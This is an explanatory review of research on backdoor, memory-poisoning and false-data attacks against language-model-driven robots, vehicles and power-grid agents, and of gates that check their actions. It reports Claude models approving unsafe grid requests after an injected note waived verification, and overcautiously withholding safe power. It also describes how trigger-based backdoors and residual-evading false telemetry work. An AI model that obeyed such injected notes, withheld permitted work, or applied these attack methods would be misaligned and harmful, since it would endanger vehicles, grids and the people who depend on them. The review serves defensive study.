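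Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* did find an effect when models had to identify malicious code. Average detection fell from 67.3% to 53.3% when misleading comments made up less than 1% of the file, but results varied widely between models. According to SecurityBrief US, one weaker model dropped from 90% to 67% after 20 comments. Several of the most capable models largely resisted small numbers of comments, and some became more likely to flag the code as the number rose. Model capability seems to explain part of the disagreement, but not all of it, because Thornton's weaker models were also resistant.

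A drone scheduler can check a false demonstration against the rules and current queue lengths, which are also in the prompt. That may be one reason why the forged record in Homaei's swarm did no measurable harm. But if a queue length is false and the prompt holds no other evidence about that queue, even a perfect reasoner would have nothing to check it against.

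## What happens when a robot's or vehicle's example prompts are poisoned?

A drone scheduler makes one choice at a time, so a bad choice soon shows up as lost packets. Some robots instead run a control program that a language model writes from a few demonstrations. If false demonstrations put a flaw in the program, the robot may work normally for a long time and cause harm only when it detects a particular object.

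### How a planner turns examples into a program

ProgPrompt, a research system for household robots, gives a language model demonstrations that each pair an instruction, such as microwaving some bread, with a short program that carries it out. The programs call ready-made functions for walking, finding objects and switching on appliances. Given a new instruction, the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it.

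A toy demonstration for a delivery vehicle might look like this:

```
Instruction: Drive slowly to the gate and stop.
Program:
    while not camera_sees("gate"):
        creep_forward()
    stop()
```

The program calls functions such as `creep_forward()` only by name, and their code sits in the robot's library. Suppose the code for `creep_forward()` moves the vehicle at walking pace unless a certain picture appears in the camera's view, in which case it speeds up. Every test without the picture will pass, and anyone who reads the program will find its logic correct. Security researchers call a hidden flaw like this, which stays inactive until something triggers it, a backdoor.

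### A backdoor with two triggers

*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used poisoned demonstrations to create such programs. It calls the result a contextual backdoor because the attacker changes the model's context but not its weights. The attacker also needs a harmful function in the robot's library, which the paper assumes arrives in a routine update with a harmless name and description.

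The text trigger controls whether the model writes a call to that function. In the driving tests, the poisoned demonstrations called the function when the instruction contained "slowly", "gradually" or "carefully". Clean demonstrations in the same prompt showed normal programs for other instructions. The visual trigger, a picture of a "helmet dog", controlled whether the function did any harm when it ran. Users supply the text trigger without knowing it, because asking a vehicle to go slowly is normal, so the attacker only has to put up the picture.

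Liu and colleagues poisoned half of the demonstrations in each prompt, usually four out of eight. Planting the function in randomly chosen examples succeeded only 20.6% of the time on a test about pairs of images, so they used language models to improve the wording. The target model wrote programs from the demonstrations, a second model judged them, and further models reworded both the demonstrations and the judge's prompt in response. This process left the example programs unchanged. After 20 rounds, the success rate on the same test was 90.5%.

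### Results in simulation

The main target was GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. The attack success rates below are for runs with both triggers. In the household test, for example, the robot had to throw away a blue phone.

| Task | Where it ran | Attack success rate | Normal performance, before and after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ProgPrompt) | Simulator | 82.5% | 18% and 16% of tasks completed |
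| Moving objects with a robot arm (VoxPoser) | Simulator | 83.3% | 66.7% and 63.3% |
| Four image tasks (Visual Programming) | Stored images | 86.6–92.5% | 0.5 to 3.4 points lower after poisoning |

Poisoning did little damage to normal performance, but the household planner completed only 18% of its tasks even before it was poisoned. Its drop of two percentage points is weak evidence that the owner of a reliable robot wouldn't notice a change.

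The model sometimes wrote the harmful call when the instruction contained no trigger word, in 7.5% of household programs and 6.7% of robot-arm programs. These mistakes do little harm to the attack, because the function still behaves normally until the picture appears. Poisoning a larger share of the demonstrations raised both the success rate and the rate of these mistakes. Google's Gemini had the highest success rate on the image-pair test, at 94.3%, but it also wrote the call without a trigger word 19.0% of the time. Liu and colleagues suspect that Gemini was better at learning from examples and so followed the poisoned ones too closely.

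### Results on real vehicles

Liu and colleagues then tested a JetBot, a small open-source robot car, on an indoor track. GPT-3.5 wrote the JetBot's programs from 12 demonstrations, six of them poisoned. They also tested a larger vehicle, built on a chassis for commercial self-driving, in a closed test zone and instructed it to go straight slowly and stop behind a box. Every instruction contained a trigger word, so the comparison below isolates the effect of the picture.

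| Hardware test | Runs per condition | Failures with the picture | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JetBot, staying in lane | 20 | 100% | 20% |
| JetBot, avoiding the car ahead | 20 | 90% | 25% |
| JetBot, parking | 20 | 95% | 25% |
| Test vehicle, stopping behind a cardboard box | 10 | 80% | 0% |

The JetBot's failures without the picture probably had little to do with the attack, because it succeeded about as often (76.7% of the time) when the instruction contained no trigger word.

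An A4-sized picture triggered the larger vehicle to hit the boxes in eight of ten runs. In the other two, its camera failed to recognise the picture because of the distance and angle. In three of the eight collisions, the vehicle started to warn and brake, but only in the last half second. With so few runs, the true collision rate could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%, but the difference from zero is still far too large to be chance.

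### How much did the poisoned examples contribute?

An attacker who can install a function in the robot's library might also be able to hide the same code in `stop()`, which nearly every program calls, and then wouldn't need to poison any demonstrations. Poisoned demonstrations are more useful to an attacker who can add functions but not change existing ones. In the robot design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, the demonstrations and the skill library are in separate stores on the server, so this attacker would need to write to both.

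Liu and colleagues also don't report how often the model calls the harmful function when it is available and all the demonstrations are clean. A model told to drive slowly might well choose a function called `slow_down()` even without poisoned demonstrations. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much of the success rate comes from the poisoning.

The hidden function makes the flaw hard to find. Five Python developers reviewed 20 of the generated programs and flagged none. When they could also read the function's code, they caught 65%, taking an average of 15.4 minutes per program. Reviewing only what the model wrote therefore does little to detect this attack.

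Adding eight clean demonstrations to the prompt lowered the attack success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%. If in-context learning simply averaged the examples, diluting the poison this much should have had a larger effect. But an example without the trigger word doesn't contradict a rule about what to do when the word is present, so the model can follow both.

Replacing the demonstrations should remove the attack completely. *MuTRAP* (2025), a paper on planting backdoors in robot planners through training, notes that a contextual backdoor leaves no lasting trace in the model's weights. Liu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could publish an "infected" copy of a model, but the copy would be harmless without the poisoned prompt.

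### BALD needs an altered model

*Can We Trust Embodied Agents?* (Jiao, Xie and colleagues, 2024) presents BALD, a set of three backdoor attacks on models that drive vehicles or plan for household robots. In all three, the attacker first fine-tunes a model, training it further on poisoned data, and publishes it for others to download. One of the attacks works through retrieved knowledge, but it also needs the fine-tuned model, so it is not an attack on the context alone.

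| BALD attack | What the attacker changes once the model is in use | Attack success rate in driving tests |
|---|---|---|
| Word injection | Adds a trigger phrase to the model's query | 100% |
| Scenario manipulation | Sets up a trigger scene, such as a grey bin in the road | 36–100% |
| Knowledge injection | Adds records to a database that the model consults | 95.2–100% in a highway simulator, 35.5% on street scenes |

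In knowledge injection, the attacker writes a database record about a distinctive scene, such as a red Mazda with its hazard lights on. The record is accurate except that it includes a trigger phrase. When the vehicle encounters a similar scene, retrieval software copies the record into the prompt as a demonstration. The trigger phrase then sets off the behaviour that the attacker trained into the model.

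The attacker changes only the context at the time of the attack, but the attack depends on the earlier training. The phrase had little effect on models that the researchers had fine-tuned on clean data. The attack also depends on the software retrieving the attacker's record. For the street scenes, that record described a grey bin, which was too general, and the software retrieved it only 35.5% of the time. The attack succeeded every time the software retrieved this record.

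The paper's abstract reports success rates of 65% to 90% for scenario manipulation, but the full results vary more widely. The attack on PaLM2, an older Google model, succeeded 100% of the time in the highway simulator and 36% of the time on the street scenes.

Jiao and colleagues also tested an attack that relied on context alone. They used BadChain, an earlier method that puts false reasoning steps in the demonstrations, against models fine-tuned on clean data. It succeeded 5.6–48.4% of the time in the driving tests and 20% of the time in the household simulator. BadChain had succeeded more than 85% of the time on general reasoning problems, and Jiao and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning. They may be right, but the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

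Liu and colleagues reached 82.5% in the same household simulator. Their model had no task-specific fine-tuning, and their demonstrations were heavily optimised. Their contextual backdoor also required less of the model, which only had to call an ordinary-looking function, whereas BadChain's had to write a visibly dangerous plan, such as putting a knife on a bed.

All of BALD's results come from simulators and driving datasets, not tests on physical hardware. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and LLaMA2-7B, so the percentages describe older models.

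### Attacks on newer models

Other researchers have since developed an attack that does not require altering the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes AgentPoison, which plants malicious demonstrations in an agent's memory or knowledge base so that a query containing a trigger retrieves them. AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time on average across three agents, for driving, question answering and healthcare, with fewer than 0.1% of stored records poisoned. The agents' normal performance fell by less than 1%.

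Two other attacks in the same analysis plant false records for an agent to use later. MemoryGraft stored malicious procedures as apparent past successes, and an agent based on GPT-4o later imitated them on similar tasks. Memmorph disguised its records as technical facts, incident reports or policies, and succeeded up to 85.9% of the time with three records. A robot that saves its past plans as examples could have the same weakness, although neither result involves a robot.

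*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026), the closest recent robot study, describes an attack that plants a rule instead of a false example. A hypothetical company sells a robot controller with an extra line hidden in its system prompt. The line requires the robot's next command to be a stop if it has just turned clockwise, stepped right and stepped left. Because the trigger is the robot's own recent behaviour, a scan of the surroundings or the user's instructions would find nothing unusual.

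The researchers tested this attack on three simulated four-legged robots controlled by Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-3-27B or Qwen2-72B. In each run, the robot had four minutes to leave a room. With the trigger, it failed to leave in 269 of 270 runs, and in the remaining run it got out before the researchers had activated the trigger. Without the trigger, it left in 240 of 270 runs. The researchers didn't compare these results with those of a controller that lacked the hidden rule, so it's unclear whether the rule caused any of the 30 failures without the trigger.

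Obidov and colleagues inserted the three moves into the robot's history themselves, so the study doesn't show how often the trigger would occur naturally. The high success rate is unsurprising because the models were following an explicit instruction in the part of their input they are supposed to trust most. It provides little evidence about whether they would pick up a harmful pattern from demonstrations.

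No published study appears to have repeated the contextual backdoor on the leading models of 2026. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, found that only two of the 58 attack studies they collected up to August directly target a robot's context or memory, and one of those is the contextual backdoor study. Better reasoning might help a model resist false logic like BadChain's, but it would help less against a harmful function whose code isn't in the prompt, because the model would have nothing suspicious to reason about.

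### Is the model or the machine to blame?

Ma and colleagues argue that many failures of robots and autonomous vehicles come from a mismatch between the model and the physical system, even when each works correctly on its own. A plan to grasp a glass quickly can make sense in words but require more acceleration than friction allows. The same action can be safe in one physical state and dangerous in another. Small errors can grow as each action changes what the robot sees next. A series of individually safe steps can also end somewhere unsafe.

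This argument draws on a survey of other work and doesn't measure how much damage each part causes, but it fits some of the backdoor results. The stop command in *Silent Sabotage* only strands a robot in a room, but the same command could cause a crash if given to a vehicle on a motorway. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly describe how a perception error can lead to flawed reasoning, then an unsafe plan and finally a dangerous action.

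The system around a model can also block an attack. *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) fine-tuned models on poisoned data containing a trigger phrase. When the data linked the phrase to malicious reasoning in plain language, the model still produced the command the user had asked for, and the robot behaved normally. When the data linked it directly to a malicious command in JSON, the structured format the robot's software expected, the robot carried out the command.

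Liu, Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that counting every failure to refuse as a successful attack overstates the danger of attacks on robots' instructions. Many attacks that succeed in text fail physically because the robot can't reach the object, lacks the skill or is stopped by a collision limit.

In the contextual backdoor, the model's mistake was a single function call. Ordinary code in the library then detected the picture and sent the dangerous motor commands. The vehicle avoided two of the ten collisions because the camera missed the picture, and late braking didn't prevent the other eight. A speed or distance check outside the model might have stopped the vehicle sooner, regardless of the program's commands.

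## Can false data lead a model to approve unsafe actions on a power grid?

On a power grid, a check outside the model often reads the same telemetry as the model, so false readings can mislead both. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) measured how often this happens on a simulated local grid, first with ordinary software making the decisions and then with three Claude models.

### The export decision

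A distribution feeder carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. The US standard that Xia uses requires its voltage to stay within 5% of a nominal value, which is 114 to 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. Engineers write voltages as a multiple of the nominal value, so the upper limit is 1.05.

Solar units raise the voltage where they feed in power, so on a sunny day with little demand, the operator may cap their exports. This wastes some of the power they could produce. When the operator receives a request to raise the cap for a group of units, it has to decide whether the extra power would push the voltage at any point on the feeder above 1.05 per unit.

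Suppose the extra power would raise the voltage at the worst point by 0.010. If the voltage there is now 1.038, it will rise to 1.048 and the request is safe, but if it is now 1.043, it will rise to 1.053 and the request is unsafe. An error of half a percent in the starting voltage is enough to reverse the decision.

### How false readings pass the error checks

Operators don't have a live meter at every point on a feeder, so they use state estimation. Software combines the available readings with a model of the grid to find the voltages that fit them best. In a simplified, linear form, the readings are

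z = Hx + e

where x is the state of the grid, H describes how each reading depends on that state, and e is measurement error. The software picks the estimate x̂ that makes the differences between z and Hx̂, called residuals, as small as possible. The usual error check raises an alarm if the residuals are still too large.

A toy grid has two unknowns, x₁ and x₂, whose true values are 5 and 3. Its three meters measure x₁, x₂, and x₁ − x₂.

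| Situation | Readings | Best estimate of x₁, x₂ | Residuals | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5, 3, 2 | 5, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One false reading | 8, 3, 2 | 7, 4 | 1, −1, −1 | 3 |
| Two matching false readings | 8, 3, 5 | 8, 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A single false reading conflicts with the other two, but two coordinated ones describe a different grid that is perfectly consistent. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works in general. If the attacker adds Hc to the readings, the estimate moves by c and the residuals don't change:

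(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings therefore pass the check whenever the true ones would have. In a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, the attacker usually needed to control only ten to put a chosen error into one part of the estimate. But the attacker also needs to know H, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge is generally hard to obtain. Their proof covers only the linear model, although the same idea works approximately on a nonlinear one.

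Gaining access to solar equipment may be the easier part of such an attack. The security company Forescout (2025) reported 46 vulnerabilities in products from three large makers of solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid. Some would have let an attacker take over the inverters. The makers have since patched the vulnerabilities.

On 29 December 2025, attackers broke into at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, they disabled the controllers that link the farms to the grid operator, often after logging in with default passwords. The operator lost contact with the farms, but they kept generating power. This was sabotage, with no reported false data, but someone who can replace a controller's software could probably also change the readings it sends.

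### An early warning about language models

Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Applying Large Language Models to Power Systems* that language models could make false data injection easier. An attacker who lacks inside knowledge of a grid might get it by questioning the operator's assistant.

Li, Yang and Sun (2024), in *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, tested something close to this. They gave five models a table of utility data and told them to reveal only summaries. Every model refused a plain request for the full table, but a reworded request made every model reveal it in all 100 tests. The table listed public counts of each utility's smart meters, so the test shows that the models leaked data but not that an attacker could learn H this way.

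The same study also describes "bad data injection", but this was standard prompt injection and involved no false telemetry. The models sorted 423 news messages by whether they reported an incident at a renewable energy site, and the attacker added a sentence telling the model to answer "no". All five models then missed every incident.

The models included GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini 2.0, so the results are now dated. Li and colleagues warned early on that outsiders could mislead grid operators through a language model, but they didn't test how a model responds to a false voltage reading.

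### A gate that simulates each action

In *TwinGridShield*, Rafy (2026) built a gate for language models that propose actions on a 14-bus test grid (a bus is a connection point). The model can propose only a few types of action, such as changing a generator's output, opening a line or cutting off some customers. The gate simulates each action on a copy of the grid, often called a digital twin, and blocks any that would overload a line, split the grid or break another set limit.

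The gate never reads the text that led to a proposal, so an attacker gains nothing by disguising an injected instruction. In 500 attacked trials, 421 proposals were unsafe. A filter for suspicious phrases let 210 of them through, while TwinGridShield blocked all 421.

That zero is weaker evidence than it seems. The proposals came from a random generator set to choose unsafe actions 84% of the time, not from a language model. The gate also used the same simulation that determined which proposals were unsafe, so any correctly written gate would score zero. Rafy acknowledges this and treats a second experiment, in which the gate's data differed from the real grid, as the main test.

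| Size of the error | Unsafe actions released when real line ratings are lower than the gate assumes | Unsafe actions released when load measurements are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.2% | 1.9% |
| 10% | 16.9% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30.1% | 5.6% |

A line's rating is the most power it can safely carry. If the gate uses a rating of 100 megawatts but the line can carry only 80, an action that sends 90 megawatts through it looks safe but overloads it. Errors in load measurements did less damage because they were random and some cancelled out. An attacker would choose errors that add up, so 5.6% is a poor guide to what false data could do.

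*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a newer checking layer that compares the messages grid agents send each other with measurements and the laws of physics, to catch mistakes the agents make when the measurements are correct. In simulation, the layer kept every voltage within limits, though simpler detectors with the same repair procedure came close. It mostly missed old messages sent again as if they were new, because an old message can still be physically consistent. Well-coordinated false telemetry would probably be hard to catch for the same reason.

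### When the agent and the gate share their evidence

Xia calls it a "shared-evidence failure" when corrupted data leads a gate to approve an action that breaks the limits. If the agent read the same data, its agreement with the gate adds no assurance, because both would have reached the same wrong answer.

Xia measured this using two simulations of a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations. One served as the real grid and was hidden from both the agent and the gate. The other was the operator's model, which relied on a few substation and switch readings, telemetry from the solar units, and demand forecasts.

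The test set had 1,654 export requests, some with an attack, some with errors in the operator's records and some with neither. All were close to the limit between safe and unsafe. The safe requests brought the highest voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495, and the unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065.

In the main test, the attacker controls all the solar telemetry and knows the operator's model and measurements, but can't change the substation readings or customers' smart meters. For each request, the attacker looks for false readings that bring the predicted voltage under the limit while changing the residuals as little as possible.

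Solar telemetry suits this attack because few other readings constrain the estimate at those points. If an attacker changes a typical solar power reading by 100 kilowatts, the estimate moves by about 99 kilowatts and the reading's residual changes by only about 1 kilowatt. The changes were also small. The largest change to any reported solar voltage was typically about half a percent.

The ordinary gate simulates the request and runs two standard error checks on the data. It would have rejected 99% of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the test without the attack, but it approved 95% of them under attack.

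A stricter limit was a poor remedy. With a safety margin of 0.5%, the gate still approved 71% of unsafe requests under attack, and it rejected 51% of safe requests when there was no attack. A 1% margin cut unsafe approvals to 22%, but the gate then rejected every safe request. The attacker knows the margin and aims below it. Asking the solar units for fresh readings didn't help either, because the attacker falsifies those too.

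### Re-checking the claim with separate meters

Xia's alternative, evidence-independent verification, adds readings from smart meters that the attacker doesn't control. It runs only after the ordinary gate has approved a request:

1. The gate simulates the request to find where the voltage would rise most, and reads four smart meters there.
2. It adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading and rejects the request if any total is above 1.05.
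3. It carries out a quarter or half of the request as a trial, and rejects the rest if the voltage doesn't change as predicted.

Suppose the real voltage in the earlier example is 1.043, but false telemetry lowers the estimate to 1.038. The ordinary gate predicts 1.048 and approves the action. The new gate reads 1.043 from the meter, predicts 1.053 and rejects it.

This gate approved 3.1% of unsafe requests under attack (95% interval 1.3 to 7.3%). It also rejected 22% of safe requests when there was no attack, mainly because smart meters are slightly inaccurate. For example, if the real voltage is 1.038 and a meter reads 0.3% too high, the predicted total is 1.051, so the gate rejects a safe request.

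The 22% applies only to requests that end near the limit. In a version without the trial, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests that ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only about 1% of those that ended 0.75 to 1% below it. An operator whose requests mostly end well below the limit would have a much smaller share of its safe requests rejected.

The benefit depended heavily on how the gate used the meters:

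| Use of four smart-meter readings | Unsafe requests approved under attack |
|---|---|
| Reject if the readings conflict with the estimate | 58% |
| Add the predicted rise, at meters where the estimated voltage is highest | 15% |
| Add the predicted rise, at meters where the predicted rise is largest | 3.2% |
| The same, followed by the trial | 3.1% |

A simple comparison works poorly because the attacker's shift is hard to distinguish from ordinary meter error. Choosing meters by estimated voltage also helps the attacker, who can lower the estimate at the most dangerous point so that the gate checks somewhere else.

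An engineer might instead feed the four readings into the state estimator with everything else. Xia compared the two approaches at settings meant to reject 10% of safe requests. The estimator let through 31.9% of unsafe requests and the direct check 8.4%. The true readings typically undid only 16% of the attack's effect in the estimator, because it weighed them against many false ones. Giving solar telemetry very little weight reduced the share of unsafe requests the estimator let through to 10.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the direct check, but this requires the operator to know in advance which source to distrust.

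The trial added almost nothing against false telemetry, but it helped when the operator's records were wrong. Feeders carry power on three separate conductors, called phases, and records sometimes list a solar unit on the wrong one. In those cases, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests even with no attacker. Smart-meter readings cut this to 28%, and the trial cut it to 12%. The meters helped less here because the operator uses the same faulty records to work out which phase each meter is on.

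### Attacks adapted to each gate

The attacker in those tests had prepared for the ordinary gate. Xia then let the attacker choose, from 18 candidates per request, the attack most likely to beat each gate. The attacker knew which meters the gate would read but not what those meters would show. The final test used new cases, with 143 unsafe requests.

One type of attack got past nearly every defense by exploiting how the operator's model predicted the voltage rise. The model added the requested increase to each unit's reported output and capped the total at the unit's maximum. Suppose a unit can produce at most 100 kilowatts, is producing 20 and asks to export 60 more. If it falsely reports 65, the model allows for an increase of only 35 and predicts too small a rise. A trial of half the request adds 30 kilowatts, which fits under the maximum, so the voltage rises exactly as predicted. With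 attacks like this available, Xia's gate approved 87% of unsafe requests, and both versions of the estimator approved 98%.

The fix was to calculate the rise from the export caps that the operator had set, which the attacker can't change. Xia then repeated the test:

| Gate, after the fix | Unsafe requests approved under the attack chosen for it |
|---|---|
| Direct check with separate meters, plus the trial | 20% |
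| Estimator that includes the meters | 78% |
| The same estimator, with little weight on solar telemetry | 36% |

The 20% figure is a better guide than the 3.1% figure to what a well-informed attacker could achieve. Most of the violations that got through were small. Among requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the attacks got only 1.7% past Xia's gate.

Even 20% may be too low, because the attacker chose from a fixed pool. Xia, who designed the gate, had also predicted that at least 90% of the remaining attacks would shift the gate's calculated rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range.

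### What the Claude models did

In November 2026, Xia put Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 in charge of the requests. Each model had seven tools for fetching the request, estimating the state of the grid, simulating an action, listing the smart meters, reading up to 12 of them, running one trial and submitting a decision. The model could approve the request in full or in part, reject it, or pass it to a human. Every tool result carried a label showing where the data came from.

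In the first set of runs, the models had no instructions to verify anything, and no gate checked their decisions. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had. For comparison, a simple script that relied on the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack.

The models caused no violations when given 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry. They read smart meters in 89–100% of runs without a gate. When the readings near the solar units were higher than the estimate, the models reduced the request, rejected it or passed it on.

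This is good evidence that current models can notice false data when they have something to compare it with, but weaker evidence of how often they would fail. The 174 requests aren't independent tests, because they come from running two versions of the attack on three models in each of 29 grid situations. The tools also made the second source easy to find, and the attacker didn't try to fool the models' own checks.

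Xia then added a note to the request, apparently from the company that manages the solar units, stating that verification wasn't required. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests in full without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all at the solar units that made the request and none where the simulation predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none.

The false telemetry made the request look safe, and in Haiku's two cases the note removed the check that would have exposed the false data. The note counts as prompt injection under the authority test, even though it reads as a statement of fact, because a company that wants to export power has no authority over how the operator checks its request.

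Without a gate, wrong phase records also led to violations in four of 23 unsafe requests for Haiku, one for Sonnet and none for Opus. Writing the verification rules into the prompt changed these counts to one for Haiku, four for Sonnet and two for Opus, differences small enough to be due to chance. The written rules were cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly still caused six violations.

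Without a gate, the models caused eight violations across the note and the phase errors. Applying Xia's gate to the same decisions would have prevented seven of them and caused no new ones.

The models were also overcautious. When there was no attack and the request was safe, they released only 68–76% of the requested power, mostly because they approved requests in part. The trusting script combined with Xia's gate released 96%. Withholding safe power is also a harm, though a milder one than an overvoltage. In seven of 1,027 runs, the models also pushed the feeder over the limit, by at most 0.07%.

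In a final experiment, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. Haiku used it in 93% of runs and Sonnet in all of them. Requiring the gate's approval didn't reduce violations, which rose from 10 to 12 for Haiku and from 11 to 14 for Sonnet, out of 164 unsafe requests each. Nearly all the violations were requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors.

For a careful model, the accuracy of the check mattered more than whether it was compulsory. Requiring the check made a large difference only for a script that never used the gate. The script's violations fell from 72 to zero, but it also released no power.

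### A model with no second source

The Claude models avoided violations by reading meters that the attacker couldn't change. Given how the attack works, they probably wouldn't have avoided them without those meters, but Xia didn't test this.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims that an agent can't check also applies to false telemetry. If the highest voltage is really 1.043 but false telemetry makes every reading match a safe feeder at 1.038, even a very capable model can't refuse the unsafe request without also refusing safe ones that look the same.

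Real attacks may leave small inconsistencies for a capable model to notice, but Xia's attack left very little. It typically raised the statistic behind one of the standard error checks by 0.9, while a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm. The drone scheduler would have similar difficulty noticing false data, because it has no independent evidence about a sensor's queue.

*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (Zhang, 2026) tested models that had to identify attacks in computer network traffic from the reports of four detection tools, with no way to tell which tools to trust. The models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, were small ones from 2024, so larger current models may do better.

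When all four tools worked, both models were at least 97% accurate. When one tool gave false reports, accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because the models declined to answer. When three tools gave the same false report, accuracy was at most 8%, and the models adopted the false answer about 40–50% of the time. Their written explanations suggest that they relied largely on how many tools agreed, which the attacker controlled.

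Zhang then added a check that compared the raw traffic with known examples, without using the tools' reports. With three of the four tools giving false reports, accuracy rose to between 84% and 88%. But when Zhang mislabelled some of the known examples, the system made mistakes even with all four tools working, because the faulty check overruled them. Xia's gate similarly depends on its smart meters, so an attacker who falsified the right four meters as well as the solar telemetry could get unsafe requests past it.

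## What kinds of degradation follow, and how do they spread?

Xia's false readings could push a feeder over its voltage limit in a single decision. Other attacks do little visible damage at first, because each decision is only slightly worse than it should be, or because a false record matters only when software reads it again. One success rate can't describe all of these harms. At least four kinds of degradation need separate measures:

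| Degradation | Example | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Lost performance | A drone collects fewer packets, or older ones | Extra loss, or extra age of the data, compared with the same run without the attack |
| Breached safety limit | The voltage leaves its permitted range | Share of runs that cross a limit, with how far and for how long |
| Lost availability | An overcautious system refuses safe requests | Share of safe work that the system refuses or delays |
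| Contamination | A false record stays in a log or memory | Number of decisions that still differ from a clean run after the attacker stops |

All four need to be measured against a baseline without an attacker. The Claude models in Xia's study withheld some safe power even without an attack, so not all power withheld during an attack should be counted as damage from it.

Preventing one kind of harm can cause another. Homaei's drone swarm rejected falsified reports but lost more packets because it relied on old reports instead.

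### How old is the data?

Packet loss doesn't capture all lost performance, because data can arrive intact and still be too old to use. Engineers measure this with the age of information, which *On the Age of Information in Multi-Source Queueing Models* (2019) defines as

Δ(t) = t − U(t)

where t is the current time and U(t) is the time at which the sensor generated the latest update received. If the latest reading to arrive dates from 12:00:00 and it is now 12:00:30, the age is 30 seconds, however quickly the reading travelled.

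Packet loss can increase while the data gets fresher, and vice versa. *The Age of Information* (2016) points out that sensors sending updates as fast as possible can create a backlog, so that the monitor receives old data. Sending the newest waiting packet first keeps the age lowest. A sensor that discards ten old readings and sends one new one therefore loses ten packets but gives the operator more recent data. Conversely, an attack on a fire-monitoring drone could do serious harm by delaying packets, even if none were lost.

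Averages can hide this harm. Suppose ten sensors normally have data 5 seconds old, and an attacker keeps the drone away from one of them for a minute. The average age rises only to 10.5 seconds, but the operator has no recent data from one part of the forest. *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management* (Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides, 2015) proposed a measure called "peak age", the highest value the age reaches just before a new update arrives, which would show this gap.

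In *FRSICL*, Emami, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a language model to choose which sensor a wildfire drone collects data from next and how fast the drone flies. They judged the model by how old the sensor data was. In one comparison, a sensor's data was 1 second old under the language model and 40 seconds old under a standard reinforcement-learning method. They acknowledge that the model is vulnerable to malicious prompts but don't test an attack on it.

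An attacker can also target the measure itself, because in this design each sensor reports the age of its own data in its status updates to the drone. Putting a new timestamp on an old reading would make it look fresh to the scheduler, and the operator's performance chart would also look normal.

### When a small bias becomes a growing failure

Whether the damage from a biased schedule stays limited or grows depends on how much spare capacity the system has. The following calculation illustrates this but doesn't describe a measured system.

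Suppose a scheduler can finish one unit of work per time slot. Work arrives at an average rate of a units per slot, and an attack misdirects a fraction p of the slots, so that they achieve nothing. The average change in the backlog per slot, as long as there is work waiting, is

a − (1 − p)

The backlog stays bounded only if a is below 1 − p. Researchers define queue stability in various ways (Neely, 2010, *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*). Here, "bounded" means that the average backlog settles at a finite value.

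With a = 0.8, the system can tolerate any p below 0.2. If at most one unit arrives per slot, and arrivals and misdirected slots are random and independent, the average backlog is a(1 − a)/(1 − p − a).

| Share of slots misdirected | Spare capacity per slot | Average backlog |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 3.2 |
| 0.19 | 0.01 | 16 |
| 0.30 | −0.10 | Grows by 0.1 per slot |

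At p = 0.1, the attack doubles a very short queue, which an operator might never notice. At p = 0.3, the backlog fills a spare buffer of 40 units in 400 slots. From then on, the system loses 0.1 units per slot, or one in eight arriving units. If the attack stops when the buffer is full, the system needs another 200 slots to clear the backlog, because its normal spare capacity is 0.2 units per slot.

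Short experiments can miss this kind of failure. After 30 slots at p = 0.3, the backlog has grown by only about three units, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The simulations of Emami's drone schedulers lasted 20 or 30 steps.

An attacker can also do lasting damage below the overall threshold by concentrating on one queue. Suppose each of ten sensors receives 0.08 units per slot and gets a tenth of the drone's visits. Misdirecting 10% of all slots is tolerable if the lost visits are spread evenly, but if they all belong to one sensor, it gets no visits and its buffer of 40 units overflows after 500 slots. A scheduler that reads the true queue lengths would send the drone back, but false telemetry could hide the growing queue.

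### Does a bad outcome correct the model?

Suppose an attack sends the drone to sensor C, and the feedback log records that the visit lost four packets. The loss is evidence against choosing C again, but the record is also a demonstration of choosing C, and more of these demonstrations will accumulate in the log if the attack continues.

In experiments without an attacker, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found that models make more mistakes on long tasks when the context contains their own earlier mistakes. Larger models didn't avoid this, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

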